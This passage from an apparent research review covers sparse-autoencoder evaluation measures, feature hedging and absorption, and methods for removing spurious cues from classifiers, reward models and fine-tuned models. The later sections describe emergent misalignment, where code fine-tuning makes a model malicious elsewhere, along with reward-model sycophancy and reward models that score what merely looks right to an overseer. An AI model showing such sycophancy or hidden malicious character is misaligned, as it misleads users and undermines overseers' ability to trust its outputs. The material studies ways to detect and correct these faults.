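SCR needs texts with two labels each, and such data is scarce. A companion measure, *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), needs only one label with several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. TPP trains a separate probe to recognise each class and finds the *N* features that contribute most to each probe. Ablating the dentist features should make the dentist probe less accurate without affecting the other four.

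If *A<sub>j</sub>* is the accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A<sub>i,j</sub>* is its accuracy after ablating the features for class *i*, the score is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i-A_{i,i})\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

For instance, if ablating each class's features lowered the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3 points on average, the score would be 0.22.

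TPP is less relevant to shortcuts than SCR. Each biography in the test has one profession, so the concepts that TPP tries to separate never occur together in its labels. A cue and the intended signal usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate.

### Which SAEs score best

In the 2024 experiments, newer SAE designs beat the standard one. On Pythia-70M, a single TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, raised profession accuracy to 90%, compared with 88% for the original SHIFT setup, which used standard SAEs throughout the model. The TopK SAE was on layer 4, so the improvement did not depend on ablating features of the token embeddings.

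*SAEBench* compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, *Matryoshka* SAEs did best on SCR and on TPP at the usual levels of sparsity, from about 40 to 200 active features per token. They beat other designs on SCR by roughly 30–40%. A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary. The first 2,000 features, say, must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 8,000, then all of them. If **x̂**<sub>m</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, the reconstruction part of the training loss is

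$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

This leads the early features to represent general concepts such as gender and the later ones to represent details. The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than some rivals at reconstructing activations, so a developer who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error could pick one that separates concepts less well. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but lower the SCR score for most SAE designs. This is probably because of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with many narrow ones, so ablating a fixed number of features removes less of the concept.

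Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports scores for two publicly available SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Features ablated | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, about 16,000 features | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| SCR, about 65,000 features | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

The smaller SAE scores higher than the larger one until the test ablates 100 features, at which point the larger one scores higher. The smaller SAE's score peaks at 50 ablated features, which suggests that ablating more features removes more of the signal than of the cue. Both SAEs recover less than half of the lost accuracy.

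Two training methods from 2026 try to improve on these designs. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE has less reason to merge them. They applied it to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features and report these SCR scores, multiplied by 100:

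| Active features per token | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary training | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked training | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masked training | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

Four of the eight scores rose by 4 to 12 points, and the other four changed by less than 2 points. TPP scores changed little, by −1.6 to +2.3 points.

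The other method, from *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), constrains each feature's two directions. The *encoder* direction determines when the feature is active, and the *decoder* direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Ordinary training lets them diverge, while aligned training keeps their inner product at exactly one. With dictionaries of about 65,000 features, aligned training raised SCR on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to about 110 active features per token, and aligned training was better beyond that.

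### How reliable are the scores?

Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, tested whether its measures can tell good SAEs from bad ones. The simplest test ran the same measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. SCR with ten features averaged 0.174, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.008. For two SAEs tested once each, the smallest difference that one could trust at the 95% level is

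$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

This is about 0.03 for SCR with either 10 or 20 features. TPP is much noisier relative to its average. With 10 features, its average was 0.025 and its standard deviation was 0.010, so a single run provides very little information.

By this standard, the four larger gains from masked training exceed the noise of the test. But training an SAE also involves chance. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. For SCR with 20 features, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variation in scores and the choice of variant for 15%. With 10 features, a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds. Chanin notes that this would happen by chance 38% of the time, so the lack of a consistent pattern matters more than the three different winners. Narayanaswamy and colleagues give one score per setting,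 so some of their gains may be luck, although all four of the large changes were improvements, which is encouraging.

Another test followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens of text. A useful score should rise as an SAE improves. When the test ablated ten features, SCR fell for both ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more ablated, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SCR rises during training, but most of that rise came in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million tokens, so both findings can be true.

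Chanin takes the decline as a sign that the measure is faulty. Longer training may instead spread a cue over more features, so that ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the cue. SCR would then still be a poor measure of overall quality, but its decline would be useful information for someone planning to use SHIFT.

The final test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Across 35 trained SAEs, SCR scores with ten features agreed fairly well with this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At 50 features the correlation was −0.31, and at 500 it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. For TPP with ten features, the correlation was about zero.

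Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, but with ten ablations it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The paper does not explain this, but the fixed number of ablations is a plausible cause. The cue in these tests consisted of one or two true features, so ablating ten features of the perfect SAE removes at least eight that are unrelated to the cue. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten features loses fewer unrelated ones. A person using SHIFT would avoid this error by stopping when the remaining features no longer looked related to gender.

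The result also depended on the artificial data. In three variations, each with only five trained SAEs, the rank correlation for SCR ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid both SCR and TPP, and recommends a larger version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

SCR did detect one defect that sparse probing, the recommended measure, does not. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that each feature was active on the right texts but had the wrong decoder direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, while the sparse probing score did not change because it depends only on the activations. Ablation subtracts the decoder direction, so an SAE with this defect would be useless for SHIFT.

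The audit weakens claims about small improvements to SAEs, including those from 2026. It casts less doubt on the large advantage of Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR with up to 20 features did distinguish between very different designs. It doesn't affect the original SHIFT results, which measure the accuracy of a classifier on real biographies.

### Different runs find different features

SAEs in general are sensitive to the training seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two large SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds may share as few as 30% of their features. Many different sets of features reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed affects which set training finds.

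One run might produce a general feature for women, while another produces separate features for "she", wives and women in medical texts. A person could see from either dictionary that gender matters. But a rarer cue could have a clear feature in one dictionary and none in the other, and a person who inspected only the latter would conclude that the classifier does not use the cue.

Brzozowski and Chung found that a second SAE tends to miss features whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly at right angles. Aligned training prevents this mismatch, and it produced dictionaries that agreed better between seeds. The inner product of the two directions correlated at 0.65 with how well a second SAE reproduced a feature, but only at 0.32 with how well a language model could describe it. A feature that is easy to name may therefore still be specific to one training run. Repeating the inspection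 with a second SAE would help catch such features, but it doubles the work.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts. This happens because the reconstruction loss is lower when the SAE gets two concepts partly right than when it gets one exactly right.

Their simplest case has two concepts and an SAE with room for one feature. In terms of the biographies, let **g** again stand for women and **n** for nurses, and suppose that every nurse in the SAE's training text is a woman. A share *p*<sub>1</sub> of texts is about women who are not nurses, and a share *p*<sub>2</sub> is about female nurses. If the encoder and decoder share one direction, and θ is its angle from **g** towards **n**, the reconstruction error is smallest when

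$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_2}{p_1}$$

The angle is zero and the feature is purely about women only if there are no nurses. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the feature contains 30% as much of **n** as of **g**, and ablating it removes 36% of the nursing signal from a female nurse's biography. If the two shares are swapped, so that most of the women are nurses, ablating it removes 91%.

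Hedging also misleads anyone who inspects the feature. In the first case, its activation is 1.25 on female nurses and 0.96 on other women, and it would be only 0.29 on a male nurse. People and language models usually look at the passages with the strongest activations. Those would all be about female nurses, so the reader could not tell whether the feature represents gender or nursing. Passages with weaker activations would help more, because the feature responds much more strongly to women who are not nurses than it would to male nurses.

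A correlation between being a nurse and being a woman is enough to cause hedging, even if not every nurse is a woman. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty prevents hedging only for some positive correlations.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. An old feature that had partly represented a missing concept should lose that part once a new feature represents it. Hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even those with 65,536 features had some. In one case they added a single feature, which learned to respond to style sheets in web page code. The old feature that lost the most in that direction responded to "rel", part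 of the code that links a page to its style sheet.

### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but allows the opposite fault, *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE's feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Detroit because each has its own feature. SAEBench gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that works on 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

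The sparsity requirement discourages the autoencoder from activating both a "Detroit" feature and an "American city" feature, because the first implies the second. The autoencoder can instead activate only the Detroit feature and let its decoder direction include the information that Detroit is an American city.

If every nurse in the training text were a woman, the nurse feature could absorb gender in the same way. Its decoder direction would be **g** + **n**, and the feature for women would be inactive on nurses. A person would see one feature about nurses and another about women, keep the first and ablate the second. Both choices would look correct, but the ablation would remove **g** from the activations for female professors and not from those for female nurses.

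A classifier retrained on the ambiguous set could then keep using gender, which would still separate female nurses from male professors perfectly. It would now classify female professors correctly but could still mistake male nurses for professors, and the feature labels would not reveal the problem.

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, as "nun" implies "woman" but "nurse" does not. It should therefore be less of a problem for the biographies than for cues that are part of the signal's meaning. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early features have to reconstruct the input without the more specific ones. But Chanin and colleagues point out that these early features form a small SAE, so they are more prone to hedging. Giving each smaller dictionary 75% of the next larger one's weight in the training loss improved TPP and sparse probing, but SCR kept rising at higher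 weights. The researchers could not explain why TPP and SCR disagreed, since both measure the same property.

Less absorption does not guarantee a better SCR score either. On Gemma-2-2B with 20 active features per token, masked training raised the absorption score from 90.8 to 94.6, where 100 means no absorption, but the SCR score fell slightly from 22.8 to 21.2.

### When cue and signal usually occur together

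Absorption is harder for a person to catch than hedging. A person can see that a hedged feature mixes two signals by looking at the right passages, such as texts about male nurses or about women in other jobs. An absorbed cue is in the decoder direction of a feature that is active only where it should be. Finding it would require checking the decoder direction as well as when the feature is active, for example by comparing that direction with the gender feature's.

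Both faults depend on the text used to train the SAE, which is usually a broad sample rather than the classifier's own data. General text mentions plenty of male nurses and female professors. In toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE with enough features learned the two true directions even when the concepts were correlated, as long as each also occurred without the other. So although SHIFT needs no counterexamples in the labelled data, the SAE's training text must contain some, and there may be too few if the cue nearly always accompanies the signal.

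## Does the method work on reward models, fine-tuned models and image classifiers?

Reward models matter more than the biography classifier, which chooses between two jobs and which no product depends on. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers train chat models to earn high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores for length, a confident tone or neat formatting, the chat model learns to write that way, whether or not its answers improve.

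### Removing a preference for Markdown

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and bullet points. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then delete the markup without changing the wording. Filtering left 500 pairs, spread evenly over chat, mathematics, code and reasoning. Both answers in a pair have the same content, so a feature that is more active on one of them is responding to the formatting.

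The six reward models in the main experiment were all built on Llama-3.1-8B, for which public SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer already existed. These SAEs reproduced the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers, so the search for features stopped there. For each pair *i* and feature *j*, the method averages the feature's activation over the tokens of each response and takes the difference:

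$$d_{i,j} = \bar f_j(\text{Markdown}_i) - \bar f_j(\text{plain}_i)$$

The mean of these differences measures the feature's strength, and their variance measures how unstable it is. With both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, the ranking score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\text{mean}_j}{\text{variance}_j + \varepsilon}$$

A feature with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1 scores about 5. It outranks a stronger but more erratic feature with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, which scores about 2. SteerRM sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero at every ordinary token, then runs the rest of the reward model's computation.

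Unlike SHIFT, SteerRM ranks features by how they respond to Markdown, without measuring how much the reward depends on them. It also uses the pairs, rather than a person, to judge relevance, so someone must suspect Markdown before the work begins. The experiment therefore tests whether SteerRM can remove a known cue, not whether it can discover one.

The test data came from RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses in varying styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the incorrect response is more elaborate on Hard. The table gives percentage accuracy on Easy / Normal / Hard. For the last column, Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in the Skywork model and ablated them in the other five.

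| Reward model | Unmodified | Own features ablated | Skywork's features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 / 74.9 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 74.1 / 56.5 | – |
| QRM | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 75.9 / 70.0 / 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 72.7 / 72.6 / 67.9 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.1 / 52.3 |
| Ins-RM | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 75.9 / 75.7 / 52.0 |
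| Tulu | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 54.2 / 63.4 / 62.3 |

With each model's own features, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by 1.0. The loss on Easy is a sign that the method is working. Suppose the reward model prefers the content of the correct response by an amount *q*, which may be negative, and gives a bonus *b* for the better style. The correct response then wins when

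$$q + b\,s > 0, \qquad s = +1 \text{ (Easy)},\; 0 \text{ (Normal)},\; -1 \text{ (Hard)}$$

On Easy, the bonus corrects the model's ranking of some pairs that it would rank wrongly on content alone. A smaller bonus corrects fewer of these pairs and reverses fewer correct rankings on Hard. With no bonus, the three accuracies would be equal.

The repair only partly closed the gap between Easy and Hard, which shrank on average from 41.9 points to 29.5, or by about 30%. Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to Markdown. RM-Bench has three versions of each response: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. A third of the Hard comparisons are therefore between a short correct answer and a longer wrong one, neither of which has any markup.

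Normal accuracy fell slightly in all six models. Unlike SHIFT, SteerRM discards the SAE's error term and passes on only the reconstruction, which changes the reward scores even before any features are ablated. The main comparison has no run with reconstruction alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from reconstruction and how much from removing the ten features.

Features found in one model carried over to others, but they also made some results worse. Using Skywork's features on Tulu raised Hard accuracy by 28.4 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 37.7. Easy accuracy was then below Hard accuracy, meaning that Tulu now favoured the plainer response. Normal accuracy also fell by 10.4 points, which the loss of a style bonus cannot explain because both responses in that set have the same style. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of these features to judge clarity or structure.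 Tulu's own features did not cause these losses, so developers should repeat the search for each reward model.

The choice of pairs also affects the results. On Skywork, the gain on the Hard split was 1.4 points with 100 pairs, 9.2 with 500 and 6.8 with 1,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs changed only one of the ten features. Sun and colleagues describe the results from 100 pairs upwards as comparable, which is true of overall accuracy but barely true of the Hard split.

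They also ran two smaller checks. On a reward model built on Gemma 2, Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy barely changed. To test a cue other than formatting, they added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 plain-text pairs. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, a loss of nine pairs, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten. They did not report how the ablation affected the original pairs, so part of the recovery could be a general change in accuracy.

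### Is the comparison strong enough?

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with one other way of editing activations. It takes the average difference **d** between the activations for Markdown and plain responses at each layer, and subtracts it from every response:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{d}$$

Average accuracy over all splits fell from 69.5% to 51.5%, close to guessing. They concluded that debiasing requires a sparse decomposition, because **d** mixes formatting with signals about quality.

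But this is a weak rival. It subtracts the full Markdown difference from plain responses too, which never contained it. It also repeats the subtraction at successive layers, although a change at one layer already carries through to the next. On Skywork the result looks like a large overcorrection, with Easy accuracy falling to 20.8% and Hard rising to 81.5%. A fairer opponent is linear erasure, which removes only as much of a direction **p**, of length one, as each response contains:

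$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

An even simpler method is to strip the Markdown from the text before scoring it. The two responses in each of the 500 pairs would then be practically identical, and the preference would disappear without any access to the model. As with deleting gendered words from the biographies, each cue would need a new rule. Stripping would also discard useful formatting, such as code blocks. It is still the obvious baseline for a cue made of visible symbols, and most of the Markdown features were in layers 1 to 3, where representations are still close to the individual tokens. SteerRM includes neither stripping nor linear erasure in its main comparisons.

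Results for other cues suggest that linear erasure would have been a strong baseline. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the final layer of five reward models. The direction for length was the difference between the average activations for long and short correct answers to the same school mathematics questions. In an older model that scored long answers higher, erasing this direction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Several newer models instead scored concise wrong answers above verbose correct ones, and erasure reduced that bias too. Average accuracy on general preference data fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

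Erasure also reduced the models' bias against hedged answers, though the right strength varied by model. Fein and colleagues tested whether models favored stated confidence when the answer was correct. Full erasure raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half-strength erasure left the second model's correlation unchanged.

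A reward model usually ends in a linear *head*, a vector **w** whose product with the final activations is the score. Erasing a direction from those activations is the same as editing the head once:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\mathbf{p}\big) = \big(\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w})\mathbf{p}\big)\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited the head in this way with several directions at once. The directions came from pairs of good and flawed answers, mostly about law and policy. The flawed answer had about the same length and structure as the good one but, for example, cited false authority or dropped a necessary caveat. Each direction was the average difference between the two answers over the pairs that fooled the reward model. The training data had only about 20 pairs for each type of flaw.

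None of these directions came from pairs that differed in Markdown. Yet on RM-Bench's Hard split, the edit raised the same Skywork model's accuracy from 54.7% to 61.2%, a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM. The starting accuracies differ, probably because the two teams averaged over subjects differently. The individual results for eight reward models average a gain of 5.3 points, although the paper's summary gives 2.4.

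Liu and colleagues tested only the Hard split, where a reward model can score higher simply by penalizing elaborate answers. Without results on the Easy and Normal splits, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better judgement. On the team's own benchmark, the edited Skywork model's accuracy at spotting polished but flawed answers fell from 84.5% to 79.8%. SteerRM's evaluation is more informative, but the evidence does not support the claim that debiasing requires sparse features.

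### Features trained to match named attributes

An ordinary SAE may have no single feature for length or flattery. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reserving one feature for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user). It does this in an SAE-like network trained on the differences between the activations for preferred and rejected responses.

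Two kinds of supervision give the reserved features their meaning. The length feature, for example, has to follow natural differences in word count, and also rise when a language model rewrites a response to be longer and fall when the rewrite is shorter. Another feature absorbs changes that all rewriting tends to cause, so that the named features don't respond to rewriting itself.

To edit the reward head, the method finds the direction **c**<sub>a</sub> in which activations vary together with feature *z<sub>a</sub>*, and reduces the head's component along it:

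$$\mathbf{c}_a = \text{Cov}(\mathbf{h}, z_a), \qquad \mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_a}{\mathbf{c}_a\cdot\mathbf{c}_a}\,\mathbf{c}_a$$

At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with the feature on the training responses. For each attribute, the method chooses the largest λ that lowers accuracy on held-out preference data by no more than two points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and combines up to four edits. This step uses the responses but not the human preference labels.

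Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks of superficial preferences. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasReducer, several edits | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| Same, with an unsupervised SAE | +5.0 | +7.4 | +1.1 |
| BiasReducer, one edit | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| One edit along the decoder direction | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
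| Further training on rewritten responses | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |

For the unsupervised version, the team picked the existing feature that correlated best with each attribute. The correlation on new data averaged 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the supervised features. Supervision helped on average, but on one of the five models the unsupervised SAE gained more on RM-Bench Hard, 8.5 points compared with 5.2 for the supervised one.

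The decoder result is more relevant to SHIFT, because SHIFT's ablations subtract decoder directions. Editing the reward head along those directions achieved almost nothing. A decoder direction only has to help reconstruct the activations alongside all the other features, so much of the reward model's information about length can lie outside it. The covariance direction includes everything that varies with length, so editing along it removes more of the bias but also risks removing more of the intended signal.

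A developer could replace *z<sub>a</sub>* with the word count and compute the covariance directly, without the autoencoder's learned features. The main experiments do not include this version, which would show how much the supervised features add to ordinary linear erasure.

Unlike SteerRM, BiasReducer also trained chat models with an edited reward model. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward model lengthened its responses from 274 words to 331 on average. With the edited one, the average was 285 words, and a language model judge rated the responses slightly higher for quality, 4.53 against 4.29 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B also gave shorter responses when trained with the edited reward model, with practically no change in quality.

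### A cue that nobody had named

All these reward-model methods start from a list of suspected cues. A 2024 Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, comes closer to the aim of SHIFT, which is to find cues that nobody listed in advance. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests in one area of biology, some on SAE features and some directly on activations. The training prompts were synthetic.

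Inspecting the feature classifier revealed a feature with a large weight towards "harmless" that was active on instructions about academic formatting. These instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data, so the classifier had learned a real correlation, but one that is irrelevant to whether a request is dangerous.

The team then appended formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making three versions of each. Both classifiers had confidently recognised the original prompts as harmful, but they judged almost all of the 900 altered ones harmless. The classifier trained on activations used no SAE features, yet it had learned the same shortcut, which is good evidence that SAE features can reveal a cue that matters to a model built without them.

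For comparison, Bricken and colleagues looked for a cue among the individual activation values with the largest weights. This led them to try adding polite thanks, which changed few verdicts. The comparison somewhat favours the features, since single activation values are hard to interpret. A stronger alternative would have been to run the whole probe over general text, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues later found a punctuation cue.

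Removing the formatting feature and retraining the classifier made it less accurate on most of the test sets. Several of those sets had the same coincidental link between formatting and the correct label, so the shortcut had produced correct answers, just as favoring better formatting does on the Easy split. A developer who judged the repair by those scores would have undone it. The removal made no difference on prompts written by people. The researchers describe all of this work as preliminary, and consider classifiers on raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

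### Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a narrower dataset, can introduce new shortcuts. One well-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples contain insecure code, but they also reflect the character of someone who hides security holes on purpose. The two always appear together in the data, so the model may learn both.

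Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025 as a remedy. CAFT removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. This resembles SHIFT with retraining, except that the language model's own weights change. The directions can come from an SAE or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Either way, someone has to identify which directions represent the unwanted concept.

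Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method called GRASP that uses neither an SAE nor labels. It reads the unwanted direction from the change in the model's weights. Write *g<sub>i</sub>* for the gradient from training example *i*, which is the change in a weight matrix that the example calls for. The total change is roughly proportional to the sum of these gradients, each of which has a shared spurious part and a task part:

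$$\Delta W \propto \sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \alpha_i\,\mathbf{u}_S\mathbf{v}_S^{\top} + g_i^{T}$$

The malicious character pushes the weights the same way in every example, with only the strength α<sub>i</sub> varying. The task pushes them in many ways, because insecure code covers many kinds of mistake. The largest single pattern in Δ*W*, given by its first pair of singular vectors **u** and **v**, should therefore be the spurious one. GRASP fine-tunes the model once to find this pair, discards the result and starts again, removing the pattern from each gradient *g*:

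$$g \leftarrow g - (\mathbf{u}^{\top} g\,\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along that direction, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The first column of figures shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers. The second shows the share of coding answers with a security hole, which counts as success because the fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to write insecure code.

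| | Misaligned answers (%) | Task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, SAE directions | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| CAFT, PCA directions | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| GRASP, 2 passes through the data | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes through the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

The SAE version of CAFT removed less than half of the misalignment, while the PCA version removed most of it but reduced task performance slightly more. On this problem, sparse features did worse than two simpler sources of directions. GRASP's lead over PCA is less certain. Zero misaligned answers among 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the CAFT figures seem to come from the earlier paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

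GRASP also worked on a small chat model trained on subtly wrong medical advice, where misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning documents. The estimated probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.40 with GRASP. The financial content of the answers scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP, so the advice got worse in both cases.

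The method depends on the cue being the stronger signal. Let *a* be the average strength of the spurious push, *t* the overall size of the task's average push and *r* the number of separate patterns over which the task is spread. With plenty of data, the researchers prove that

$$|\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}_S|\;|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}_S| \;\ge\; 1-\frac{2t}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

A value of 1 means GRASP has found the cue's direction exactly. If the cue is ten times as strong as a task with four patterns, the bound is 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task has only one pattern, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. Telling nurses from professors may be like the second case. The largest pattern could then be profession itself, and blocking it would damage the intended signal. GRASP also doesn't identify what the patterns it finds represent. The researchers recommend inspecting the singular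 vectors and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them, so GRASP still needs human judgement, as SHIFT does.

### Image classifiers

Recent evidence on image classifiers is more about labels than sparse features. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the method that did best without group labels used altered copies of images. Like SteerRM's Markdown pairs, these copies change some properties of an example and keep its label. SteerRM uses its pairs to choose features, whereas the image method trains the classifier on the copies directly and doesn't need access to its internal features.

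Which use is better may depend on the task. Training on rewritten responses improved reward models by 2.0 points on RM-Bench Hard, while BiasReducer's edits improved them by 8.3. Delzer and Bender's study did not test sparse features, so it does not settle the question for images. Applying SHIFT to an image model would require an SAE for that model and a person who can recognise a cue from the pictures that activate a feature. A person may easily recognise a hospital's mark in the corner of a scan but struggle to recognise a slight difference in contrast.

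### Models that behave identically in training

SHIFT came out of a larger proposal by Marks and colleagues to examine the features a model uses, and to reject or repair the model if it uses the wrong criterion. Suppose one reward model scores responses by whether they are right, another scores them by whether they will look right to a human overseer, and both give the same score to every response the overseer can check. Their scores then differ only on questions that are too hard for the overseer, where relying on the wrong model would do the most harm. In the biography experiment, profession stands in for what is right and gender for what looks right.

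Formatting and length are closer to the real problem, since they make an answer look better, and sycophancy is closer still. Researchers could measure progress on formatting and length only because RM-Bench records which answers are correct. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model judged correctly without any suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The five models agreed with the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Erasing a direction for agreement did not solve this, because whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other harm.

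BiasReducer had more success, though by a different measure. The judge gave the two chat models trained with its edited reward model sycophancy scores of 0.04 and 0.03, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 for those trained with the original. The edited reward model combined corrections for several attributes, so the sycophancy correction may explain only part of the drop. The judge also did not test whether the reward model preferred true answers to ones the user wanted to hear.

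Fine-tuning offers a pair of models that nearly fits the proposal. Both learn to write the same insecure code, but one is trained on examples with a malicious purpose and the other on examples with an educational purpose. Only the first shows emergent misalignment, meaning that it also behaves maliciously outside coding. A few general questions are enough to identify it without examining its internals. In a harder test, a person would see only the features that each model uses when it writes code, and would have to say which model had learned the malicious character.

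## Do language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics?

SHIFT and related methods look for information that a model should ignore. A simple arithmetic problem like "226 − 68 =" contains no such information, since both numbers and the minus sign matter. But a model might reach 158 by following a procedure that works for any two numbers, recalling the answer from its training text, or combining rough rules that all favour 158. These methods would lead to different mistakes on other numbers, but a user who sees only correct answers can't tell which one the model used.

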